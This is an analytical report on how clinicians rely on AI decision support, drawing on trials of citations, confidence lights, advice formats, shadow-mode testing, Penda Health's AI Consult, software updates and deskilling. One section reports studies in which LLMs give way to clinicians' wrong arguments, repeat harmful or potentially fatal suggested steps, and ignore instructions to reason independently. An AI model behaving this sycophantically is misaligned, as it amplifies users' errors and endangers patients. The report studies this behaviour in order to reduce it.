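Even so, these results are more encouraging than those for highlighting. A radiologist can check a written claim about the patient against the history and the scan. A better test would give every group the same diagnoses, some of them wrong, and vary only the reasoning.

Some newer LLM systems also display the searches and calculations they make before giving a recommendation. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a young woman with a racing heart and poorly controlled asthma. Without outside tools, the LLM recommended adenosine, the usual first treatment. With them, it searched the guidelines, found that adenosine is dangerous in severe asthma and recommended verapamil instead. A doctor who saw this search could check both the patient's asthma and the guideline.

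In that study, three physicians reviewed 315 cases and preferred the reasoning from the version with tools in 84% of them. They ranked outputs by how willing they would be to adopt them, but didn't diagnose or treat anyone, and they sometimes ranked a wrong output first. The study is good evidence that physicians like seeing the searches, but it doesn't show that seeing them helps anyone catch a mistake.

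### Citations

Many LLM assistants cite their sources. Typically, software searches a library of guidelines and textbooks and gives the most relevant passages to the LLM, which writes an answer and lists the passages it used. In principle, a reader can then check the answer against those passages.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built CORA, an assistant of this kind for dermatology. They tested it on 46 physicians from 21 countries, most of whom had at least four years' experience after specialist training. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question alone, they saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage contained enough information to support that answer, and kept or changed their own.

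Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. Chanda and colleagues then calculated relative AI reliance (RAIR, switching to right advice after a wrong first answer) and relative self-reliance (RSR, keeping a right first answer against wrong advice). They did so separately for answers that seemed to have a supporting citation and those that didn't.

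| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 77% (93 of 121) | 34% (17 of 50) |
| RSR | 35% (8 of 23) | 92% (23 of 25) |

When physicians thought a citation supported CORA's answer, they were much more likely to accept correct advice and much less likely to resist incorrect advice. On average, the benefit was much larger than the harm because CORA was usually right.

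The published counts also show that apparent support was only a weak sign that CORA was right. In these disagreements, physicians saw support for 71% of CORA's right answers (121 of 171) and 48% of its wrong ones (23 of 48), so apparent support multiplied the odds that CORA was right by only about 1.5. But physicians treated it as a strong sign, switching to CORA's answer in 75% of the disagreements where they saw support and in 25% of those where they didn't.

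This led to errors in both directions. When physicians saw no support for CORA's answer, it was still right in 50 of the 75 disagreements, but they switched to its answer in only 17 of those 50. When a citation seems irrelevant, it makes more sense to look for evidence elsewhere than to assume that the answer is wrong.

Chanda and colleagues didn't randomly assign good and bad citations, so they can't show that passages that seemed to support an answer caused physicians to change their minds. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to switch to that answer. No group saw the answers without citations, and a second look at each question may have raised accuracy by itself. The RSR of 35% is also based on only 23 decisions, and the true figure could plausibly be between 17%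 and 53%.

The citations were probably better than a doctor would usually get. The software rated its evidence as sufficient for less than half of the original questions, and the researchers chose only from those. They also highlighted the relevant sentences. But they hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks, and a doctor might defer even more to a passage from a famous guideline.

A cited passage can be accurate and on topic without supporting the recommendation. Suppose an LLM recommends doxycycline for a pregnant woman with rosacea and cites a guideline that says doxycycline works for rosacea. The passage is correct, but doctors generally avoid doxycycline in pregnancy. The doctor needs to check whether the passage supports this treatment for this patient, because checking only that it matches the disease would falsely reassure her.

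Chanda and colleagues also cite a study in which citations increased people's stated trust in LLM answers even when the researchers had chosen the citations at random. They suggest that designers test displays that warn users when a search found little, or that distinguish a source that proves the answer from one that is only about the same subject. To find out whether citations themselves mislead physicians, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians right or wrong answers with supporting, merely relevant, contradictory or no citations.

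### Confidence signals

LLMs tend to sound equally fluent whether they are right or wrong. In interviews for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026), 17 of 22 participants worried about AI that is wrong but seems certain. One surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistakes are usually detectable, partly from "the uncertainty in their voice". Confidence signals are meant to give users a similar cue.

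*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested two cues together on 72 physicians with AI training. All of them assessed six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, with deliberate errors in three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, orange or green light. The rating was the average of scores from three LLMs of different families.

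Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the entire gain came from the three flawed vignettes, they scored about 15 points higher on those. This is a useful improvement, particularly because the same team's earlier trial of 44 physicians suggests that training alone leaves physicians vulnerable to planted errors.

The researchers tested the benchmark statement and the traffic light together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped physicians find the errors, because a benchmark figure is the same for every patient. It can make a doctor more or less cautious in general, but she can't use it to decide which recommendation to doubt. The average score also doesn't show whether orange and red lights made physicians reject some correct recommendations.

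Planted errors may be unusually easy for other LLMs to detect. The researchers altered the recommendations themselves, so there was little reason to expect the three rating models to make the same mistakes. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, models that learned from similar texts may make the same one and give the recommendation a green light. The green light would then make the doctor more confident in a wrong recommendation. Researchers could check this by testing the three models on errors that ChatGPT made on its own.

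An average can also hide disagreement between models. Ratings of 95, 90 and 25 average 70, and so do three ratings of 70. In the first case, one model may have detected something important. A display could show the doctor that the models' ratings differed, and ideally why.

Red lights would also mean less in practice than in a trial where half the recommendations are wrong, just as positive tests mean less when a disease is rare. Suppose a light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones:

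| | Trial: 500 of 1,000 wrong | Practice: 50 of 1,000 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Red lights on wrong advice | 400 | 40 |
| Red lights on right advice | 50 | 95 |
| Share of red lights that mark wrong advice | 89% | 30% |

A hospital should therefore explain that red means "check this one" and tell doctors how many red lights to expect.

### One recommendation or several

A system could also present its advice less firmly by listing several options, which might force doctors to think for themselves. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested this on 228 American critical care physicians.

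The researchers used real records to write six vignettes about complicated patients with sepsis. For each patient, physicians chose one of 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and vasopressors (drugs such as noradrenaline). The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to see the AI's single recommendation, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Every physician also treated one patient without AI. Five experienced specialists had rated every choice, and the researchers counted how often physicians picked one of the top-rated treatments.

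| What physicians saw | Picked a top-rated treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No format led to significantly better decisions than having no AI. Showing a single recommendation did lead to significantly better choices than showing options to avoid. Its nine-point advantage over no AI could be due to chance (P = 0.08), or it may be real and the experiment too small to confirm it.

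The advice was poor because the researchers deliberately chose difficult patients. In the records of 6,928 other patients, the AI's recommendations appeared better overall than the original doctors' decisions. This advantage disappeared in complex cases, where patients had many abnormal results or the plausible treatments varied widely. An overall accuracy figure would therefore have misled doctors about the patients they most wanted help with.

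Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the advice they were given, partly because they often adapted it. For example, if the AI recommended more than a litre of fluid and one vasopressor, a physician might keep the vasopressor but give less fluid. Sivaraman and colleagues call this a neighbouring plan. When the advice was poor, physicians who chose a neighbouring plan picked a top-rated treatment much more often than those whose plans differed more from the advice.

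The researchers think that disagreeing with the AI made physicians reconsider the patient, and a few participants wrote that the advice made them think harder. But with only six patients, the best treatments may have been next to the poor recommendations by chance. In that case, any small adjustment would have looked like good judgement.

Physicians chose exactly the recommended plan in 27% of cases when they worked with AI, compared with 8% when they worked without it. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice.

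Lists of options didn't prevent over-reliance either. Physicians who saw options to consider shifted towards them whether they were good or poor. When the AI wrongly warned against good treatments, physicians chose them in 4% of cases, compared with 16% without the warning. The experiment therefore gives hospitals no reason to prefer a list to a single recommendation for complicated patients with sepsis, though easier cases might be different.

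### Whether the AI or the doctor goes first

Doctors could also protect their independence by reaching a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared this order with the reverse among 70 American physicians, almost all in internal medicine. The researchers instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each vignette independently and then produce a table of where it and the physician agreed and disagreed. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other wrote down their answers first, pasted them into the system with the vignette, and could then revise them.

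Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Before seeing the AI's output, the second group scored 75% using ordinary references. This is the trial's only figure for physicians without AI, so some of that group's improvement may have come from looking at the case again.

Physicians scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient, when the AI gave its opinion first. But the AI alone averaged 87%, so being strongly influenced by it would usually have helped. The trial didn't deliberately introduce errors into the AI's output, so it can't show which order is safer when the AI is wrong. Even with a good AI, physicians' scores on these parts fell in 8% of the cases where the AI gave the second opinion.

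When the AI went second, its opinion was not very independent of the physician's. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the cases where it had already received them, and in 3% of those where it hadn't. The researchers had instructed it to ignore the physician's answers when making its own analysis.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) studied this more thoroughly, using 61 published cases and 21 configurations of eight LLMs. Each LLM first listed possible diagnoses from the case alone. The researchers then gave it the case again, along with diagnoses and suggested next steps they had prepared as a clinician's input.

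On average, the LLMs included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often when the clinician's list included it and 5.4 points less often when the list left it out. Some of the increase was probably due to copying. The decrease was about 30 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

The misleading clinician also suggested harmful next steps, some of which expert raters thought could lead to a patient's death. In 20 attempts at each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of these potentially fatal steps at least once, while Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting repeated 11%. A doctor who saw her own dangerous idea in the LLM's plan could easily take it as confirmation.

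Lopez and colleagues also had the simulated clinician argue with the LLMs. GPT-4o gave way in 100% of the cases where it was wrong and the clinician was right, and in 97% of those where it was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis. A doctor could therefore learn almost nothing about which diagnosis was correct from the fact that it gave way. GPT-5 with reasoning enabled gave way in about 27% and 6% of these cases, respectively. It gave way much less often when it was wrong, but a doctor could learn more from the rare occasions when it did.

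Other cues in a prompt can have a similar effect. The Radiological Society of North America's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which prompts that exploited deference to authority reduced LLMs' accuracy on text-only radiology questions from 85% to 64%.

Telling the system that the clinician is unsure helps somewhat. When Lopez and colleagues added a statement that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning, GPT-5 (without extra reasoning) recovered the ten points it had lost to misleading input. The statement did not reduce the benefit of expert input, but it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions.

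For LLMs that tend to agree with users, Lopez and colleagues recommend asking for the model's opinion before giving one's own. A doctor can do this and still follow the advice to think first by writing down her diagnosis outside the chat, giving the LLM only the patient's facts, and then comparing the two answers. Neither team tested this sequence. It would take a little longer, and the facts she chose to include could still reveal her opinion to the LLM.

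### Which signals separate right advice from wrong

The signals that did badly can all make advice more convincing without adding much independent evidence that it is right. The highlighting on an image comes from the same model as the prediction, so both can reflect the same fault. An LLM picks citations to go with its own answer. If a doctor has already given an LLM her diagnosis, its agreement may do little more than repeat her view.

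Information from outside the model and the conversation looks more promising. In the heartbeat experiment described earlier, showing physicians similar beats from the training data seems to have helped them resist wrong predictions. Ratings from other LLMs may also help, as long as those LLMs don't make the same mistakes. Step-by-step reasoning is probably somewhere in between, because the model writes it but a doctor can check its claims against the patient's record.

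A hospital can test many of these signals before any clinician sees them. It could count how often a green light or high confidence rating appears in 100 past cases where the system was right and in 100 where it was wrong. If the signal appears in 90 of the first group and 80 of the second, the hospital should leave it off the screen. If it appears in 90 and 20 respectively, the hospital should test whether clinicians use it well by giving some of them the signal and others only the recommendation, and comparing the two groups' RAIR and RSR.

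## The first months of use, and keeping understanding up to date

Simulations use patients that someone has chosen. A hospital can test a system on the patients who actually arrive by first running it silently, without showing its output to staff. Once clinicians can see the output, the hospital can watch how they use it in the first months, while their habits are still forming.

### Shadow mode, step by step

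In shadow mode, also called silent deployment or a silent trial, a model runs on live cases but staff don't see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that detects kidney obstruction in infants from ultrasound images. Its AUC was 0.90 in earlier tests but 0.50 on live cases, which is no better than chance. The team found and corrected the causes, and the AUC recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91. If the hospital had relied on the first figure, its clinicians would have spent their first weeks learning from a system that didn't work.

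A hospital could organise a silent period like this:

1. **Log everything.** For each patient, the software records the inputs it received, its output, the time the output arrived and the version in use. The hospital adds what clinicians decided without the AI and, later, what happened to the patient.
2. **Check the basics.** *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends looking at missing data, delays, performance in subgroups and how often the model meets patients it wasn't built for.
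3. **Find the errors.** Staff compare outputs with the patients' outcomes or with another reference standard, such as an expert panel's diagnosis.
4. **Review them.** Clinicians look at the cases where the system and the treating doctor disagreed, plus a random sample where they agreed. Without that sample, reviewers would never find the cases that both got wrong.
5. **Tell the users.** The local error rates go on the label, and the most typical errors become cases for onboarding, before anyone switches the output on.

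The third step can be difficult. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient had surgery, but the decision to operate also depends on the surgeon's judgement and the family's preferences. Some of a model's apparent errors may therefore be cases where another surgeon would have agreed with it.

The fifth step is easy to leave out because other people need the findings too. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS project in which staff reviewed the hidden outputs afterwards and used the findings for the software's settings, clinical validation and safety case. Radiologists about to use such a system need the same findings in a shorter form. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that silent trials vary widely in their terms and reporting and that no formal guidance exists, so there is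 no standard procedure to copy.

Shadow mode can't show what clinicians will do with the output. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* suggests following it with tests of whether users understand the system, then a limited pilot in which a person approves each action and staff have a tested fallback.

### Penda Health's first version

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has had three years of academic training and a year's supervised internship. In February 2024, Penda added an LLM assistant called AI Consult to its record software. Clinicians could press a button to get its feedback on the patient they were seeing.

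Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, studied this first version through system logs and interviews with staff. Use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Staff said they were sceptical at first, and some had feared the software would replace them. Their trust grew with training, support from colleagues and improvements to the software. But some clinicians asked for help only with complex cases, so the tool couldn't catch mistakes in cases they wrongly thought were simple.

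Clinicians rated 31% of the AI's responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were a thumbs-up. But *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians who reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%), and that 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. Some of the 67 may have matched what the clinician already planned to do. Even so, a clinician who likes nearly everything the system produces is unlikely to be a good judge of when it is dangerous.

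Penda's own early audit of 100 visits had found no unsafe responses. If 7.8% of responses had been harmful, the chance of finding none would have been below 0.1%, so the two sets of reviewers probably applied different standards or reviewed different kinds of cases. A hospital that audits its own system should have outsiders judge at least some of the same cases.

### Alerts that clinicians left unresolved

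The second version, from January 2025, automatically checked the record whenever clinicians finished a section. It displayed a green tick, a yellow bell they could open or ignore, or a red pop-up they had to acknowledge. They could still leave their plan unchanged.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how Penda introduced the tool. From 30 January to 18 April, a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics had the tool. During this rollout, it ran in shadow mode for the other clinicians, so Penda could see which alerts they would have received and use them as a comparison group. OpenAI, which makes the underlying LLM, funded the study and helped analyse it.

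Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", where at least one part still had a red alert after the final check. At first, this was 35–40% both for clinicians who could see the alerts and for those who couldn't. Clinicians who could see them were resolving hardly any more problems, even though Penda's reviewers thought the alerts were mostly good.

Penda sent people to watch clinicians at every clinic and found that the software often responded too slowly. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so warnings about the prescription came when they were awkward to act on. Testing the alerts' accuracy would not have revealed either problem.

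Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. From March, Penda also coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit and chose strong performers at each clinic as peer champions, who explained how they used the tool. Each clinician received their own left-in-red rate and their rank among colleagues, which surprised many of them.

Independent physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, then rated a sample of the notes for errors.

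| Measure | First month | March to mid-April |
|---|---|---|
| Visits left in red, clinicians with alerts | 35–40% at the start | Fell to 20% |
| Visits left in red, clinicians without alerts | 35–40% at the start | About 40% |
| Relative reduction in diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval) | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Relative reduction in treatment errors (95% confidence interval) | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

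The fall in unresolved alerts is convincing because the comparison group didn't change. But the software became faster at around the same time, so it is harder to credit the coaching. Korom and colleagues also take the larger reduction in errors as evidence for active support, but this apparent improvement could be chance. A rough calculation from their confidence intervals, comparing the effect in the two periods, gives P values of about 0.07 for treatment errors and 0.18 for diagnostic errors.

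A supervisor who watched only the average would also have missed a group whom the support didn't reach. The best tenth of clinicians went from leaving 20% or fewer of their visits in red to leaving none, but the clinicians with the highest rates got worse towards the end. Korom and colleagues think the clinicians who got worse may have been generally disengaged.

More fundamentally, the left-in-red rate is a flawed measure of understanding because a clinician can get a perfect score by obeying every alert. Ranking clinicians on it could teach them to over-rely on the system. Penda's teaching sessions also used real cases in which someone had acted on a red alert and improved the patient's care. These cases help persuade clinicians to read alerts, but clinicians also need to see cases where a colleague was right to reject one.

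Nor does a green tick mean that all is well. The independent physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits whose treatment section ended in red, and in 34% of those that ended in green. The colours do carry information, but a clinician who takes green as approval will be wrong about a third of the time. (The physicians were strict, or the care was poor, or both. They often disagreed with each other about whether a visit contained an error.)

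### The randomised trial

A trial of the same tool began four days after the rollout ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death.

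Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians didn't. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups of clinicians saw very different numbers of patients at some clinics. The trial found no clear benefit to patients, though it can't rule out a modest one. It had enough patients to detect a halving of failures, but not a much smaller reduction. Michigan Public (2026) reports an estimate by Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, that a large enough trial would need about 139,000 people.

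The panel of family physicians who reviewed the notes preferred those written with the tool. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times higher, and the result for treatment plans was similar. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinicians' choice was justified in only 28%.

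Clinicians still often relied too little on good alerts, and the researchers had added no incentives to use the tool. The trial is therefore a fair test of what happens when a clinic switches on a system without special effort, but it isn't a fair test of the coaching. Some clinicians in the comparison group may also have used the tool during the rollout and kept what they learned, which would make the tool look less useful than it is.

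### What experience teaches

In Penda's logs, the share of visits where the first check came up red fell from 45% to 35% during the rollout among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed at 45–50% among the others. Clinicians with the tool seem to have learned what it would flag and dealt with it beforehand. They may well have become better at taking a history. But learning what the tool flags is different from learning when it is wrong, which they need to know to reject its advice.

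*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested that kind of learning in two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 invented patients with a fictitious disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately found out whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups in the first experiment and did nothing for either in the second.

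| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Gave the drug to "highly sensitive" patients | 89% | 78% |
| Gave the drug to "less sensitive" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 out of 100 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
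| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

After 60 patients, the physicians still believed the labels. Only those in the first experiment rated the AI's reliability, giving it an average of 3.65 out of 5. Their individual ratings didn't predict how often they gave the drug, so stated trust was again a poor guide to behaviour.

In the first experiment, the physicians' decisions made the labels look right. They gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 19 of those 30 would have recovered, compared with about 14 of the other 30. A physician who noticed this difference could easily have credited the AI. To discover this mistake, she would have had to compare the two groups' recovery rates among only the patients who had received the drug.

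The evidence in the first experiment was also limited. A typical physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other, too few to reliably notice a real difference of 25 percentage points between the groups. Trusting the label was therefore defensible for someone who knew nothing else about the disease. The physicians' judgment in the second experiment is harder to excuse. A typical physician treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, and the two groups recovered equally often. Physicians rated the drug as roughly moderately effective, even though these results were enough to reject that conclusion.

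Vinas and colleagues advise caution about applying the results to hospitals, where doctors know the disease and have much more information about each patient. The researchers also did not tell participants whether anyone had tested the AI, and physicians might have paid more attention to the recoveries if they had been told it was experimental.

Ordinary practice gives doctors worse feedback than this experiment did. Feedback often arrives late, as when a cancer that a radiologist missed on a mammogram is found a year or two later. It may also never arrive. Penda phones patients eight days after a visit, but in the rollout it obtained outcomes for only about 39% of them. Failures are also rare. Each clinician with the tool had about 90 patients in the randomised trial and two treatment failures among them, too few to learn anything about the AI.

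Treatment can also hide whether the advice was right. Suppose the sepsis model raises an alert, the doctor gives antibiotics and the patient recovers. The antibiotics may have saved him, or he may never have had sepsis. The doctor can't withhold treatment from the next patient to find out. If the model raises no alert and a patient gets worse, the doctor can learn of the miss, but only if the patient comes back to the same hospital.

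Hospitals therefore have to supply the feedback themselves. The silent period is the best source, because the AI has not yet influenced anyone's treatment. After launch, a department could review a random sample of cases each month, with the final diagnosis where there is one, and show clinicians the wrong advice they accepted and the right advice they rejected.

### When the system changes

A clinician's good understanding of a system can be out of date a year later. According to *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, performance can decline as patients, scanners, coding systems and workflows change. If a nursing home opens nearby, for example, the hospital might use the sepsis model on many more patients over 80, in whom false alarms are common. The software would be the same, but a doctor's sense of how often to believe an alert would be wrong. Even a change in when people write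 their notes can matter, as it did at Penda.

Software updates change a system abruptly, and a more accurate version doesn't guarantee better decisions. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had online workers learn when an AI system made mistakes on an invented task, then replaced it with a more accurate version. When the new version made mistakes in cases where workers had learned to trust the system, the workers and the AI did worse together than before the update.

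An invented example shows how this can happen. Software reads 80 of 100 X-rays correctly. The 20 it gets wrong are the ones taken on portable machines, and the radiologist knows this. She accepts its output on the other 80 and reads the portable ones herself, getting 18 right, for a total of 98. An update then raises the software's accuracy to 85%. It now gets 15 of the 20 portable scans right but makes ten new errors on the others. If the radiologist keeps dividing the scans this way, the total falls to 70 + 18 = 88, ten fewer than before the update, even though the software's own accuracy rose by five points.

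Bansal and colleagues proposed a measure of how well an update preserves what users have learned:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

In this example, the new version is still right on 70 of the 80 cases the old version got right, or 87.5%. A hospital can calculate this figure by running the new version in shadow mode beside the old one. The ten cases that only the old version got right are also the ones to show users before the switch. The experiment did not involve medicine, and its error patterns were easier to learn than most real ones, so the size of the effect in a hospital is unknown.

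LLM assistants can change in more ways than an image reader can. Penda designed AI Consult so that the underlying model could be replaced, and adjusted the instructions and alert thresholds during the first month of the rollout. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* says that a hospital should consider testing again after any change to models, prompts, knowledge sources or interfaces. That would also be a sensible time to ask whether users need to hear about the change. Agweyu and colleagues used one release of GPT-4o in their trial and describe their results as a benchmark for that time, because newer models will behave differently.

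### What the rules say about notice

In the United States, a manufacturer can agree with the FDA in advance on certain future changes to a device, under a predetermined change control plan, and then make them without a new application. FDA guidance recommends that manufacturers state in the labelling that the device has such a plan and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use, and that they revise the labelling as changes take effect. But clinicians seldom reread labelling, and an update that doesn't change the screen may need no new user testing, as the FDA's example of the gut-lesion software showed.

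The EU's AI Act will require the instructions for high-risk systems to describe any changes the provider had planned by the original assessment. A substantial change outside that plan will need a new assessment. For medical devices, these duties don't apply until August 2028. Neither set of rules requires anyone to check that clinicians have noticed a change and adjusted to it.

Some tools fall outside device rules. Kenya's regulator, for example, decided that AI Consult was beyond its scope. A hospital buying such a tool should have a contract that requires the vendor to give notice of updates, list what changed, allow enough time to test the new version silently, and let the hospital keep the old version until staff are ready.

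### Whether clinicians lose skill

Agweyu and colleagues warn that relying on a system for a long time could erode clinicians' skills, and cite a Polish study that has become the main evidence for this. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres that had introduced software for spotting polyps during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. After its introduction, doctors used the software for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

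The usual measure of colonoscopy quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, that share fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If doctors this experienced can get worse in three months, trainees might be at greater risk.

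The study can't establish that the AI caused the drop, because the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, and that busier or more tired doctors might find fewer adenomas. He also doubted that people with decades of experience would lose skill so quickly.

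Another reason for doubt is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations done with AI, compared with 28.4% of those done without it a few months earlier. This kind of software usually increases detection, so something else may have changed too, such as the patients or the workload. Doctors may also have started searching less carefully, whether the software was on or off. A better study would randomly assign doctors to several months with or without the AI, then test both groups without it.

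At Penda, by contrast, clinicians with the tool started fewer visits in red as time went on, but the tool was still running when they wrote those notes. Obong'o and colleagues observe that researchers have hardly studied how withdrawing such a tool affects the quality of care. The effect may depend on the tool's design, because a system that comments on a clinician's own plan makes her form one first, while software that marks polyps on a screen lets a doctor wait for the mark.

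I think the evidence for loss of skill is suggestive but weak. The possibility still deserves attention because human oversight depends on the user being able to judge a case without help. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the AI was wrong in 20, and the clinician alone was right in 10 of those. With a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 60%, she kept her right answer in 6 of those 10. If her skill faded until she was right alone in only 5, she would keep 3 at the same RSR. A hospital that tracked only RSR would see no change, even though the number of AI errors reaching patients, out of the 10 she could once have corrected, would rise from 4 to 7.

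To notice such a decline, a hospital also has to measure how accurate clinicians are without the AI. Every few months, it could give them a short set of past cases with confirmed diagnoses, first without the AI's output and then with it, and plant some errors in the output as a refresher. Because the cases are past ones, no patient would lose the benefit of the AI. If a clinician's unaided answers got worse, she would need practice in reading scans or examining patients, because another lesson about the software wouldn't restore her ability to check it.

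## What patients understand

A hospital can teach its clinicians about an AI system and test them every few months, but most patients encounter the system only once or twice, often without knowing it, and nobody tests them. When a doctor uses the system, she decides whether to accept its output, so her patient mostly needs to know enough to ask questions, choose a treatment and come back if something seems wrong. But a patient who asks a chatbot at home has to judge the output himself.

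### What a doctor could tell a patient

Suppose a screening service uses software like the invented example earlier, with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and 1% of the women it screens have cancer. The service could tell a woman four things:

| Fact | What she might hear | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| AI was involved | "Software also checked your scan." | Ask about it, or ask for a person to look again |
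| What it did | "It marked places that looked suspicious." | Avoid assuming that it made the diagnosis |
| How often it errs | "Of every 12 women it flags, about 11 don't have cancer. It misses about 1 cancer in 10." | Worry less about a flag, and report a new lump even after a clear result |
| Who decided | "Two radiologists read your scan and decided to call you back." | Know whom to question |

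The third fact is the hardest to state well. A figure such as "90% accurate" can lead a patient to make the mistake described earlier about what a flag means, and expressing it as counts of people makes that mistake less likely. The figures also describe the software alone, while the patient's result comes from radiologists who use it. She would learn more from the error rate of the whole service, if the service has that figure.

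Telling a patient about the software is different from asking for her consent, because consent only means something if she can refuse. If the service can't take her scan out of the system, it is more honest to tell her so and offer a human review. Patients seem to want to be told. In the Geneva workshops, Bjelogrlic and colleagues found that disclosure of AI use was among the topics participants raised most often, before anyone suggested a list.

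### What the law requires

The United States has no general federal rule that doctors must tell patients when they use AI, but some states have their own rules. Since January 2026, Texas has required healthcare providers to disclose the use of AI in a service or treatment by the day that care starts, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. Another Texas law, in force since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell patients and to review the AI's output.

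Since January 2025, California has required messages written by generative AI about a patient's clinical information to include a notice that AI generated them and instructions for reaching a human. Clinics can leave out the notice if a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message. Patients most need the notice when a tired doctor has approved a draft after only a glance, but the clinic may leave it out then too.

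From December 2027, under the Digital Omnibus, Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will require organisations to tell people when certain high-risk AI systems make or help make decisions about them. The duty covers systems used for emergency triage and for deciding eligibility for public healthcare, among other uses. It doesn't cover software that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device, so Article 26 won't require a hospital to tell a patient that AI read their scan. Since August 2026, Article 50 has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

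The United Kingdom has no statute specifically about telling patients that a clinician used AI. The Supreme Court's 2015 judgment in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* requires doctors to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives in terms they can understand. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant. The case concerned childbirth, and how the test applies to AI is unsettled. Data protection law adds safeguards for significant decisions that software makes alone, but these don't help most patients, because a clinician usually makes the final decision.

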